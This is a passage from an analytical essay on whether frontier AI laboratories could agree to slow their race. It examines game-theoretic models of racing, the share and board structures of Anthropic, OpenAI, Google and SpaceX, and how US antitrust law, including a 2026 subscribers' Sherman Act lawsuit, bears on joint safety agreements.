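The right-hand side is 1/2 with these scores, as it was with the earlier scores of 4, 3 and 2. If δ is 0.9, then δ⁶ is about 0.53 and δ⁷ about 0.48, so the rival must find the breach within six periods.

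Now suppose each period also has a 10 per cent chance of ending the contest, because somebody wins for good or something goes catastrophically wrong. The next period then counts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times as much as the current one. Since 0.81³ is about 0.53 and 0.81⁴ is about 0.43, the rival has only three periods.

The chance that the contest ends suddenly probably weakens deterrence much more than ordinary impatience does, because a leader who expects the decisive breakthrough soon has little to fear from a punishment that comes after it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that laboratories discount the future by about 3 per cent a year. A laboratory that patient gives the next quarter a weight of more than 0.99, and the threat of renewed racing would deter it even if a breach took 23 years to discover. If there is also a 10 per cent chance each quarter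 that the contest ends, the threat would deter it only if a breach were discovered within 18 months.

Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI partner, notes that mutual defection is an equilibrium of any such game. If each laboratory expects the other to race, neither gains by holding back alone, however patient both are.

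### What friendship could change in the game

Personal ties could change what each leader expects the other to do, which decides whether two patient laboratories both hold back or both race. Amodei's long acquaintance with Hassabis is most useful for shaping these expectations.

Personal ties could also lower T, the score for racing alone, if a leader would be ashamed to cheat a friend. If shame reduces T from 5 to 4, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the rival has ten periods to detect a breach instead of six, or five instead of three if the contest might end. But money raises T, and a leader would have to value a friend's good opinion highly for it to offset a large commercial prize. If T is 9, the threshold is 3/4, and the rival has two periods, or one if the contest might end.

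Finally, ties could shorten k, the time a breach stays hidden. People who have worked together hear about each other's work, and a researcher who moves to a rival may have a good idea of what the old employer was planning. But a chief executive who is cheating will hide it from friends too, and friends may be slower than strangers to suspect each other. They may also hesitate to retaliate. If Hassabis gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt for two extra periods, Amodei would gain as much as if the breach had stayed hidden for two more periods, so trust that helps the two reach an agreement could weaken the threat that enforces it.

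Friendship does little to change P, the result when everyone races, or how soon the contest might end. Friends also cannot easily design a better agreement. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) studied agreements in which a breach sets off a public alarm with some fixed probability. Dasdan proved that if there are no false alarms and the worst punishment for a cheat is that the others return to racing, no arrangement based on public information can sustain permanent restraint where the simple threat of racing forever fails. The proof does not cover outside penalties, such as fines, which could lower T directly and work equally well whether or not the leaders are friends.

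### A model of three racing laboratories

In a November 2026 paper, Gan tries to measure how much of the race comes from commercial rivalry. The paper covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, and what researchers learn about safety makes every later model less dangerous.

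A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one of them wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half the industry's value at that point. Finishing early makes a laboratory more likely to win but does not guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

The laboratories go faster than they would choose to go together, for two reasons. Each one's speed endangers all three, but it counts only its own loss. Each also hopes to take the prize from the others, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from who wins it. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce the danger. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if

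V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start helps in the contest, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, so V must be at least 0.083. Of this, the contest contributes 0.075. If the laboratories instead followed a common rule, which set one pace for all of them to maximise their joint value, they would accept the delay whenever V was at least 0.0025. A racing laboratory therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month.

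| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule | 0.06% at that laboratory, 35% at the others | 69 at that laboratory, about 20 at the others | 57% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory instead begins by counting all the harm that its own research might do to the industry, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing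 the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap, and the average is 44 per cent.

So if the model is right, commercial rivalry explains roughly half of the extra risk, or somewhat more. But Gan did not measure the strength of the contest. The paper takes the 50 per cent research share and the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets κ to whatever value makes racing laboratories choose 50 per cent. Gan acknowledges that this largely fixes the contest's part in the inequality above. The model therefore shows only how strong the rivalry would have to be to explain such a race.

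The common rule is also close to a complete halt, and it is hard to imagine any of the four leaders accepting that for nearly six years. A more realistic case in the paper limits the delay to 12 months, the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei has said he hopes to gain. The laboratories then spend 7.7 per cent of their computing power on capability, and the risk still falls from 75 to 47 per cent.

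### What happens when one laboratory slows down

Amodei has suggested that trustworthy companies could set good standards and embarrass the rest into following. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals also slow, from 50 to 35 per cent. They do so because speed gains them slightly less when they have one fewer competitor to take the prize from, not because they are embarrassed. The risk falls to 57 per cent, and this reduction is 27 per cent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

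Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would still benefit the world enormously, but one company would bear the loss. By Gan's formula for the contest, its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in 80. A founder who cared enough about the danger might accept that, but would find it difficult to explain to investors who had bought shares in the hope of the prize.

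In the model, laboratories also spend a larger share of their computing power on capability when there are more competitors: 11 per cent with two laboratories, 50 per cent with three, and 95 per cent, the maximum allowed, with four. Each founder who left to start a safer laboratory may therefore have made the race worse, even if the new laboratory was more careful than the old one.

The model predicts that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. This is the opposite of Szilard's remedy. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what was published. The model also implies that the safety ideas Amodei and Hassabis exchange would not slow their companies, because sharing them leaves each company's lead intact.

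Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each laboratory free to choose its own speed. Better audits might make companies work harder on safety, but in Gan's model the companies would use some of the extra safety to go faster. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing laboratories would raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving none to serve customers. The risk would fall to about 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the laboratories used the same share for safety and moved at a common pace.

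### When profit-seeking firms would hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, even about companies that care only about profit. In their model, two firms developing AI can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than AI advances when a firm works at full speed. Once the best AI model passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

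If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing no longer makes sense for either, and the leader stops some distance past the threshold and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Personal ties could make the most difference in this middle range.

The model also implies that two firms starting level at the threshold profit more from pacing along it than from racing if the yearly hazard from racing is above (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of development, and α − β is the growth in profits when both firms advance together at top speed for a year. If safety research moves at half the top speed and a year of joint racing raises profits by 10 per cent, pacing is more profitable when the hazard is above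 5 per cent a year. The hazard may have to be higher than that before neither firm is tempted to break away.

The two papers differ mainly in how firms can respond to a rival. In Gan's model, laboratories choose one research share and keep it throughout, so they can't respond when a rival speeds up, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond at once. Real laboratories fall somewhere between, because they can change course but often don't know what the others are training. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where firms can hide their newest capabilities until release, pacing is harder to sustain. That version probably fits Anthropic and OpenAI better, because both hold internal models much stronger than the ones they sell.

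A pause also becomes harder to sustain over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper about two countries, Gan (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats later can move faster. At the start of a joint pause, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Two years later, it needs less than six months. In Gan's example, the agreement can last until about month 19, or about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Laboratories that paused together would have the same problem, and an evaluator quick enough to catch a breach in the first year might be too slow in the third.

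### Who can commit Anthropic

An agreement also needs people with the power to carry it out. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who inside each laboratory can stop the training of a frontier system, and whether that decision would hold if competitors continued. They want evidence that somebody has used or tested this power, because otherwise there is only a claim that it exists.

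Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty gives the directors some legal protection if shareholders object to a slowdown, but it doesn't require them to order one. The company has five kinds of share.

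| Shares | Who holds them | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of votes on ordinary matters |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on ordinary matters |
| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few limited matters |
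| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

Amodei does not control the founders' share alone. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The founders can therefore outvote everyone else as long as most of them get along, so in this one company, friendship among a few people carries legal power over a frontier laboratory. Amodei and four co-founders signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", so most of those who control the vote probably want the means to slow AI down.

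The trust is supposed to be a check on them. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trust chooses four of the seven directors and can stop some company decisions, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal report.

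The trust probably could not stop Anthropic's founders from racing. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule it, and the trustees look like a sound governance body but not one built around AI safety. The details are hard to check because the agreement that governs the trust is not public. In early October 2026, one of the four board seats the trust can fill was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. If the two groups had split, Dario Amodei would have decided, because the chief executive had the power to break a tie.

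### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause alone

In the safety policy it adopted in 2023, Anthropic went beyond what its structure requires and promised to pause if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause on its own while competitors continued.

Anthropic's statements since then have made restraint conditional on others. In June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, it suggested in a post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would let evaluators in even if other companies did not, but would pace development only if the whole industry did.

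A respectable argument supports this change. In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory that holds back alone gets the worst score, and the promise that can sustain cooperation is to hold back if the others do. But if every company waits for the others to hold back first, none will. Gan's model also does not support the claim that a lone pause achieves nothing, since in that model it achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

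The withdrawal also showed rivals that Anthropic could rewrite a policy it had written for itself when keeping it became expensive. Altman and Hassabis have reason to wonder whether Anthropic would keep a promise to pace development under the same pressure.

### What investors can do without votes

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. It kept about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that the founders' special share was meant to protect them from outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). It does that fairly well, since public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or remove the directors the trust appoints.

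Even without a vote, shareholders can make a slowdown painful for Anthropic by selling their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and shrinks the wealth of employees, whom rivals are eager to hire. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that the company's duty to the public could itself lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

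Suppliers may have a stronger hold on the companies. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a lower estimate of up to $517 billion for agreements made in the 11 months to August. They argue that this capital is a bet on speed and will prevent the companies from slowing down.

They overstate the point. Anthropic has to pay for its computers whether or not it trains new models on them, and it could use them to serve customers instead. Gan makes a similar point about the common rule, which moves computing power from research to customers. Anthropic also needs money less urgently than its reputation suggests. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected it to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market, but Mowshowitz calculates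 that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If all the laboratories slowed together, Anthropic could probably pay its bills by selling the models it has.

Anthropic probably couldn't slow down alone for long, because customers would move to whoever had the better model. Mowshowitz also finds in the prospectus a business plan centred on recursive self-improvement, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. A month later, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive therefore wants to restrict something the company has told investors it needs to do, though a law that bound everyone would resolve the contradiction.

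### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. It worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race that left no time for safety. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

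Joining a rival would be a far greater sacrifice than pacing, because the laboratory would give up its own chance of the prize. It would also leave one fewer competitor. In Gan's model, going from three racing laboratories to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent, a bigger reduction than one laboratory achieves by nearly stopping.

The promise is weak because OpenAI decides when it applies. Altman would have to conclude that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, and the most likely candidate in 2026 would be Anthropic. The charter also left the terms to be agreed case by case, and OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. The decision depends so heavily on what one laboratory's leaders think of another's that a good relationship between two leaders could have made the promise useful, but the rift between Altman and Amodei makes it nearly useless between their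 companies.

### The 2023 board crisis

OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when Altman was briefly out of power. A nonprofit board then controlled the company, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on the board's members. In theory, this arrangement strongly favored restraint, because the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission and could act against the investors' wishes.

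On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors did not say he had built something dangerous, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that what happened inside the board remains contested. An independent review later found a breakdown in trust. The crisis therefore tested whether the board could overrule a chief executive whom staff and investors wanted to keep, not whether a board could stop a training run.

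Press reports at the time said the board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and that he declined. Sutskever, who was on the board, later testified that he did not know which side had made contact first. He opposed the merger, while other directors were more favourable, and he recalled that it fell through because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. Old connections between the companies may have made the conversation easier to start, but they could not have persuaded OpenAI's employees to stay, and most were threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. If those employees had left, Amodei would have led a company without the people who built its models, and Microsoft would have become a frontier laboratory itself.

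Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Sutskever had voted to fire him but then signed the employees' letter demanding his return. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a power to stop that somebody has actually used. OpenAI's board used its strongest power when it removed Altman, but it could not make the decision last. In any agreement, a director's legal right to stop a company means little if the staff can leave for a rival with enough computers to employ them.

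After a restructuring in 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the directors of the business. But the events of 2023 suggest that Altman's real power comes from employees and investors. He could probably commit OpenAI to a slowdown they accepted, but he has not had to try imposing one they opposed, and it is much less clear that he could.

### Google and SpaceX

Hassabis, who knows and trusts Amodei, has the friendliest tie to a rival but perhaps the least power to act on it. He no longer runs Google DeepMind, whose head reports to Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, don't share that tie, but they too control their company, through special shares that give them a majority of the votes at Alphabet.

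Google could restrain its AI work more easily than its rivals in one respect, because it earns most of its money from advertising and does not depend on selling models. But it has reason to fear that a rival's AI will replace its search engine. Because the plan to make DeepMind independent failed, Hassabis can persuade Google's leaders but cannot commit the company to restraint.

Musk, by contrast, runs SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, and controls most of its votes, so he could order a slowdown without winning over a board or a parent company. One phone call to him could settle the matter, but his word would be hard to rely on because nobody at SpaceX could hold him to it. In 2023 he joined the other signatories of an open letter in asking laboratories to pause, and he founded xAI the same year.

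### Does founder control make restraint easier?

Defenders of these arrangements can fairly reply that the laboratories differ from ordinary firms. In a company with one vote per share, investors who disliked a slowdown could replace the directors. Investors can't do that at Anthropic, and they can't easily do it at SpaceX or Alphabet. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing is easier to sustain if firms take account of even some of the losses a disaster would cause to the rest of society. Founder control lets a leader who worries about those losses act on that concern without being dismissed for it.

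This is a real advantage, and Anthropic has already used some of it. It withheld Mythos at a cost to its business, and no shareholder could have forced it to do otherwise. But founder control removes only the pressure that comes through votes. Gan's model has no impatient shareholders, yet its laboratories still race because each counts only its own losses and wants the prize. Founders with complete control of their companies would face the same choice if they wanted the prize, or believed that the world would be safer with it in the right hands.

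The case for cross-investment is that a company which owns part of its rival loses less if the rival wins. Gan doesn't include this, but the model can be extended. Let w be the value that each laboratory places on a dollar of a rival's payoff, compared with a dollar of its own. The condition for accepting another month of delay becomes

V ≥ [Nr + (1 − w)κ(N − 1)π] / [1 + w(N − 1)].

This is the racing condition when w is 0 and the common rule when w is 1. With three laboratories and w = 0.2, V has to be at least 0.048 instead of 0.083. This threshold is slightly below the one for a race between two laboratories, so even partial shared ownership could reduce the chance of catastrophe substantially, from 75 to about 53 per cent.

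The real investments are much less mutual than in this example, where all three laboratories have a stake in one another. Google owns part of Anthropic, and according to Zinner it bought about $10 billion more around the flotation. It also bought into SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX owned an AI laboratory. There are no known stakes of similar size in the other direction, so Amodei and Musk gain nothing when Google does well. Google's stake in Anthropic would also restrain Google only if its managers wanted the return on those shares as much as they want Gemini to win, and the people who decide how fast to train Gemini may not think about the shares. Hassabis's reported personal stake has the same limit, since he no longer runs the laboratory.

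Google's other dealings with Anthropic further complicate its motives. It supplies Anthropic and has agreed to help finance it, and after the share purchase Anthropic could still ask for another $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers Anthropic loans to help pay for it, also bought about $1 billion of shares. An investor that is also a supplier profits when Anthropic buys more computers. It would have good reason to oppose a slowdown that left those computers idle, but not one in which they stayed busy serving customers.

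Founder control also creates a problem that is smaller at ordinary companies. A leader whom nobody can overrule can promise restraint but can also abandon it, which matters just as much to a rival deciding whether to slow down. Amodei could make a more believable promise by giving up some of his control. For instance, Anthropic's trust could be given the power to block any training run that broke a published limit, with no way for the founders and employees to overrule it.

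## Antitrust law and agreements among competitors

Anthropic can slow its own work, or bind itself to do so, without breaking antitrust law. If it promises OpenAI to slow down in return for the same promise, both companies may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which since 1890 has prohibited "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Customers harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their loss. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, though prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for blatant schemes such as price-fixing.

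A plaintiff has to prove that competitors made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. The leaders' personal ties are mostly relevant to whether they made an agreement, while their fears about AI are mostly relevant to whether the restraint was reasonable.

### What counts as an agreement

Under antitrust law, two chief executives who settle on a common plan over the phone have made an agreement, even if they relied on trust instead of a signed contract. But companies are allowed to watch their competitors and copy them. If Anthropic slows down, and OpenAI notices and decides by itself to do the same, they have not made an agreement.

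Companies that copy each other can look the same from outside as companies that conspire. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and that parallel behaviour plus an accusation is too little. Telephone and internet subscribers had sued the big regional phone companies, which had mostly stayed out of one another's territories after Congress opened local markets to competition in 1996. The subscribers quoted one company's chief executive, who had said that moving into a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar but would not be right. The Court threw the case out because the former monopolies had their own reasons to stay in their own territories. Plaintiffs must usually meet this plausibility standard before they can demand a company's emails.

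Courts therefore look for further evidence, which lawyers call "plus factors". One is behaviour that would make no sense for a company acting alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory always does worse by holding back than by racing, so if several hold back at once, a court may suspect that they agreed to. A plaintiff could also cite a June essay, quoted by Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did too and could prove it.

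An open invitation can also lead to an illegal agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to stop cheaper cinemas from undercutting the chain's tickets. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received it. There was no direct proof that the distributors had talked to one another, but they largely did what the letter asked. The Supreme Court held that this was enough for an illegal agreement, because they knew the letter invited joint action and took part.

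### Dinners, emails and friends

Friendship between competitors is legal, and courts do not treat a chance to conspire as proof of a conspiracy. The dissent in *Twombly* quoted Adam Smith's remark that people of the same trade seldom meet, even for fun, without the conversation ending in a conspiracy against the public. The majority replied that Smith would be surprised to see a pinmaker sued merely for belonging to the same guild as a competitor who charged the same price.

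Private meetings become evidence of collusion when suspicious behaviour follows them. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. Her opinion said that the publishers' chief executives had been meeting without their lawyers in the private dining rooms of Manhattan restaurants.

Silicon Valley has already had something close to a restraint network, which limited competition for staff. In the 2000s Apple, Google and several other companies agreed not to recruit one another's employees. When a Google recruiter approached an Apple engineer in 2007, Apple's Steve Jobs complained to Eric Schmidt, who ran Google and sat on Apple's board, and Google fired the recruiter. The Justice Department sued six companies in 2010. The bosses' emails were also central to a case brought by employees, which four of the companies, including Apple and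 Google, settled in 2015 for $415 million.

The recruiting agreement is encouraging evidence that a few technology leaders can agree informally, notice a breach and punish it within days. But they had much less at stake than the AI laboratories do, since they could easily recruit elsewhere. The ties that made the agreement work also produced evidence for the employees' lawyers.

Amodei's public remarks about Hassabis could help a plaintiff in the same way. At Davos, he said the two of them could work out the "question of competition between me and Demis". He probably meant that they could agree on safety, but a plaintiff's lawyer would present the remark as an offer to settle a question of competition in private. Neither that remark nor Hassabis's reported investment in Anthropic proves an agreement, but both would make one easier to infer if the two companies later slowed down together.

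### Why a safety motive may not help

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without considering the companies' reasons, because such agreements almost always hurt customers. Price-fixing is the best-known kind. Joint limits on output are another, and Felstead cites the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily treat the two alike.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show the harm. The companies can then show the benefits, and the plaintiff can respond that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

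Safety is a difficult defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry that wanted an exception had to persuade Congress.

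The laboratories usually argue for pacing by saying that competition forces everyone to cut corners, which is very close to the engineers' argument. A lawyer would do better to argue that customers will buy more AI if they can trust it, so the agreement improves the product and helps the market work. But that argument supports common safety checks much better than it supports slower research.

A court could also find AI a harder case than engineering. The engineers' rule covered every job, including ones where low fees endangered nobody, while a pause might apply only to models that failed a test. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to such a pause because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. That is a reasonable hope, but lawyers who relied on it would be advising their company to risk years of litigation on an argument the Supreme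 Court has rejected once.

### Sharing findings, agreeing tests and slowing research

Sharing safety findings carries the least antitrust risk. If OpenAI tells Anthropic about an accident or a new jailbreak, neither company has promised to sell less or to delay anything, and courts generally judge such exchanges case by case instead of condemning them automatically. The main worry is that the companies will also share competitively sensitive information, which Felstead lists among the antitrust problems that joint safety work can raise. An accident report that included the model's planned release date would be much riskier than one that described only the accident.

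In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, told companies that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if done properly. One reason they gave was that such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. Safety findings are technical too, but a technical detail may be an AI laboratory's most valuable business secret.

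Agreeing on common tests is riskier, though usually lawful. Industries often set technical standards, and courts mostly judge them under the rule of reason. Courts become suspicious when some competitors use a standard to shut out others. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit paid for 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in buildings. They said plastic was a fire hazard. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court upheld the judgment against the largest producer of steel conduit.

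The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have to avoid looking like the conduit makers. It would help if competitors could join, if independent experts wrote the tests, and if each laboratory decided for itself how to respond to a bad result. If the members agreed that nobody may release a model that fails, they would be restricting products as well as measuring them.

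An agreement to slow capability research carries the most legal risk. Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume work once the danger has been investigated and reduced to an agreed level. The scheme's legal risk depends on how the laboratories commit to it.

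| Design | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each laboratory decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each laboratory signs its own contract with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
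| Formal pact | The laboratories promise one another to pause | High, because a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it automatically |

Amodei's embedded evaluators carry little antitrust risk as long as each company decides on its own to invite them in. But if the evaluators report breaches to the company's rivals, and the rivals have agreed how to respond, the arrangement starts to resemble the shared auditor. Felstead observes that the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also prove an agreement in court.

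Courts also have a reason to distrust agreements about research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The carmakers had agreed to pool their research, supposedly for the public good, and the government alleged that they also agreed not to install any device before the others did. They settled without admitting guilt. An agreement to slow research can make the public less safe, and a judge may find it hard to tell in advance whether an agreement among AI laboratories would do so.

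The threat of a lawsuit also changes the repeated game from the opening section, with its scores of 4, 3 and 2. Let c be the expected legal cost of each round of joint restraint, which a friend's promise does not reduce. Holding back is then worthwhile only if δ, the weight on the next round, is at least (1 + c)/2. If c is 0.5, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and if c reaches 1, no laboratory is patient enough.

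### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders endorsed slower development, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs want treble damages, an order stopping the agreement and a jury trial. They hope to represent all paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the United States.

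The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake, and they accept that any one company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. Competitors have long had the right to lobby together, under a doctrine named after the Supreme Court's 1961 *Noerr* decision.

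The complaint cites no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and relies on these statements:

- The employees' petition of July, which mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".
- Amodei's essay of 12 September, which the plaintiffs treat as the offer.
- The replies by Musk, Altman and Hassabis that day, which they treat as acceptance.
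- Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.
- Confirmation the next day by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver. Stan reports that the plaintiffs' complaint also cites this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and cites their decision to go ahead anyway as proof of intent. If courts accept that argument, a company that openly raises a legal worry will be worse off than one that says nothing.

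The plaintiffs have more evidence of an agreement than the subscribers in *Twombly* had. Amodei issued an invitation, his competitors answered it within hours, and OpenAI has admitted to weeks of talks. As in *Interstate Circuit*, each leader could see who else was invited. But the film distributors in that case carried out specific terms, while the September replies named no rate, date or model. Because the replies were so vague, they are weak evidence of a conspiracy, as they are of restraint. A leader can agree with an essay without agreeing to do what it recommends, and the talks Lehane mentioned were apparently about standards.

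The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. Their loss would be hard to estimate, because a slowdown deprives them of models that nobody has built. In the short run they might gain, since a laboratory that does less research can use more of its computers to serve customers. Damages could still be large. If a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, they would lose $1.2 billion. Trebled damages would be $3.6 billion, and any one defendant could owe the whole amount.

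The case seems to be at an early stage. The press covered the filing widely in September, but there appear to be no reports since then of a ruling, dismissal or settlement.

### The argument over a waiver

In his essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between laboratories "or at least" enabled them. Officials would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to take part. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said OpenAI could begin the work without an exemption or a new law.

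Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they seem to have had different work in mind. Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in AI, which OpenAI can start to do by letting evaluators in and joining a standards body. Amodei's plan also included agreed limits on the rate of progress, which come much closer to a limit on output. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, sides partly with Altman in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing procedures leave the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, though some procedures offer more protection than others.

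Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer is useful but doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and Felstead points out that state attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials decide. Informal encouragement offers even less protection. In 1940, the Supreme Court said that oil companies that had propped up petrol prices would have gained no immunity even if officials had known of the scheme and quietly approved it. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn to agree on standards among themselves, but that instruction probably wouldn't protect them from a suit like *Buist*.

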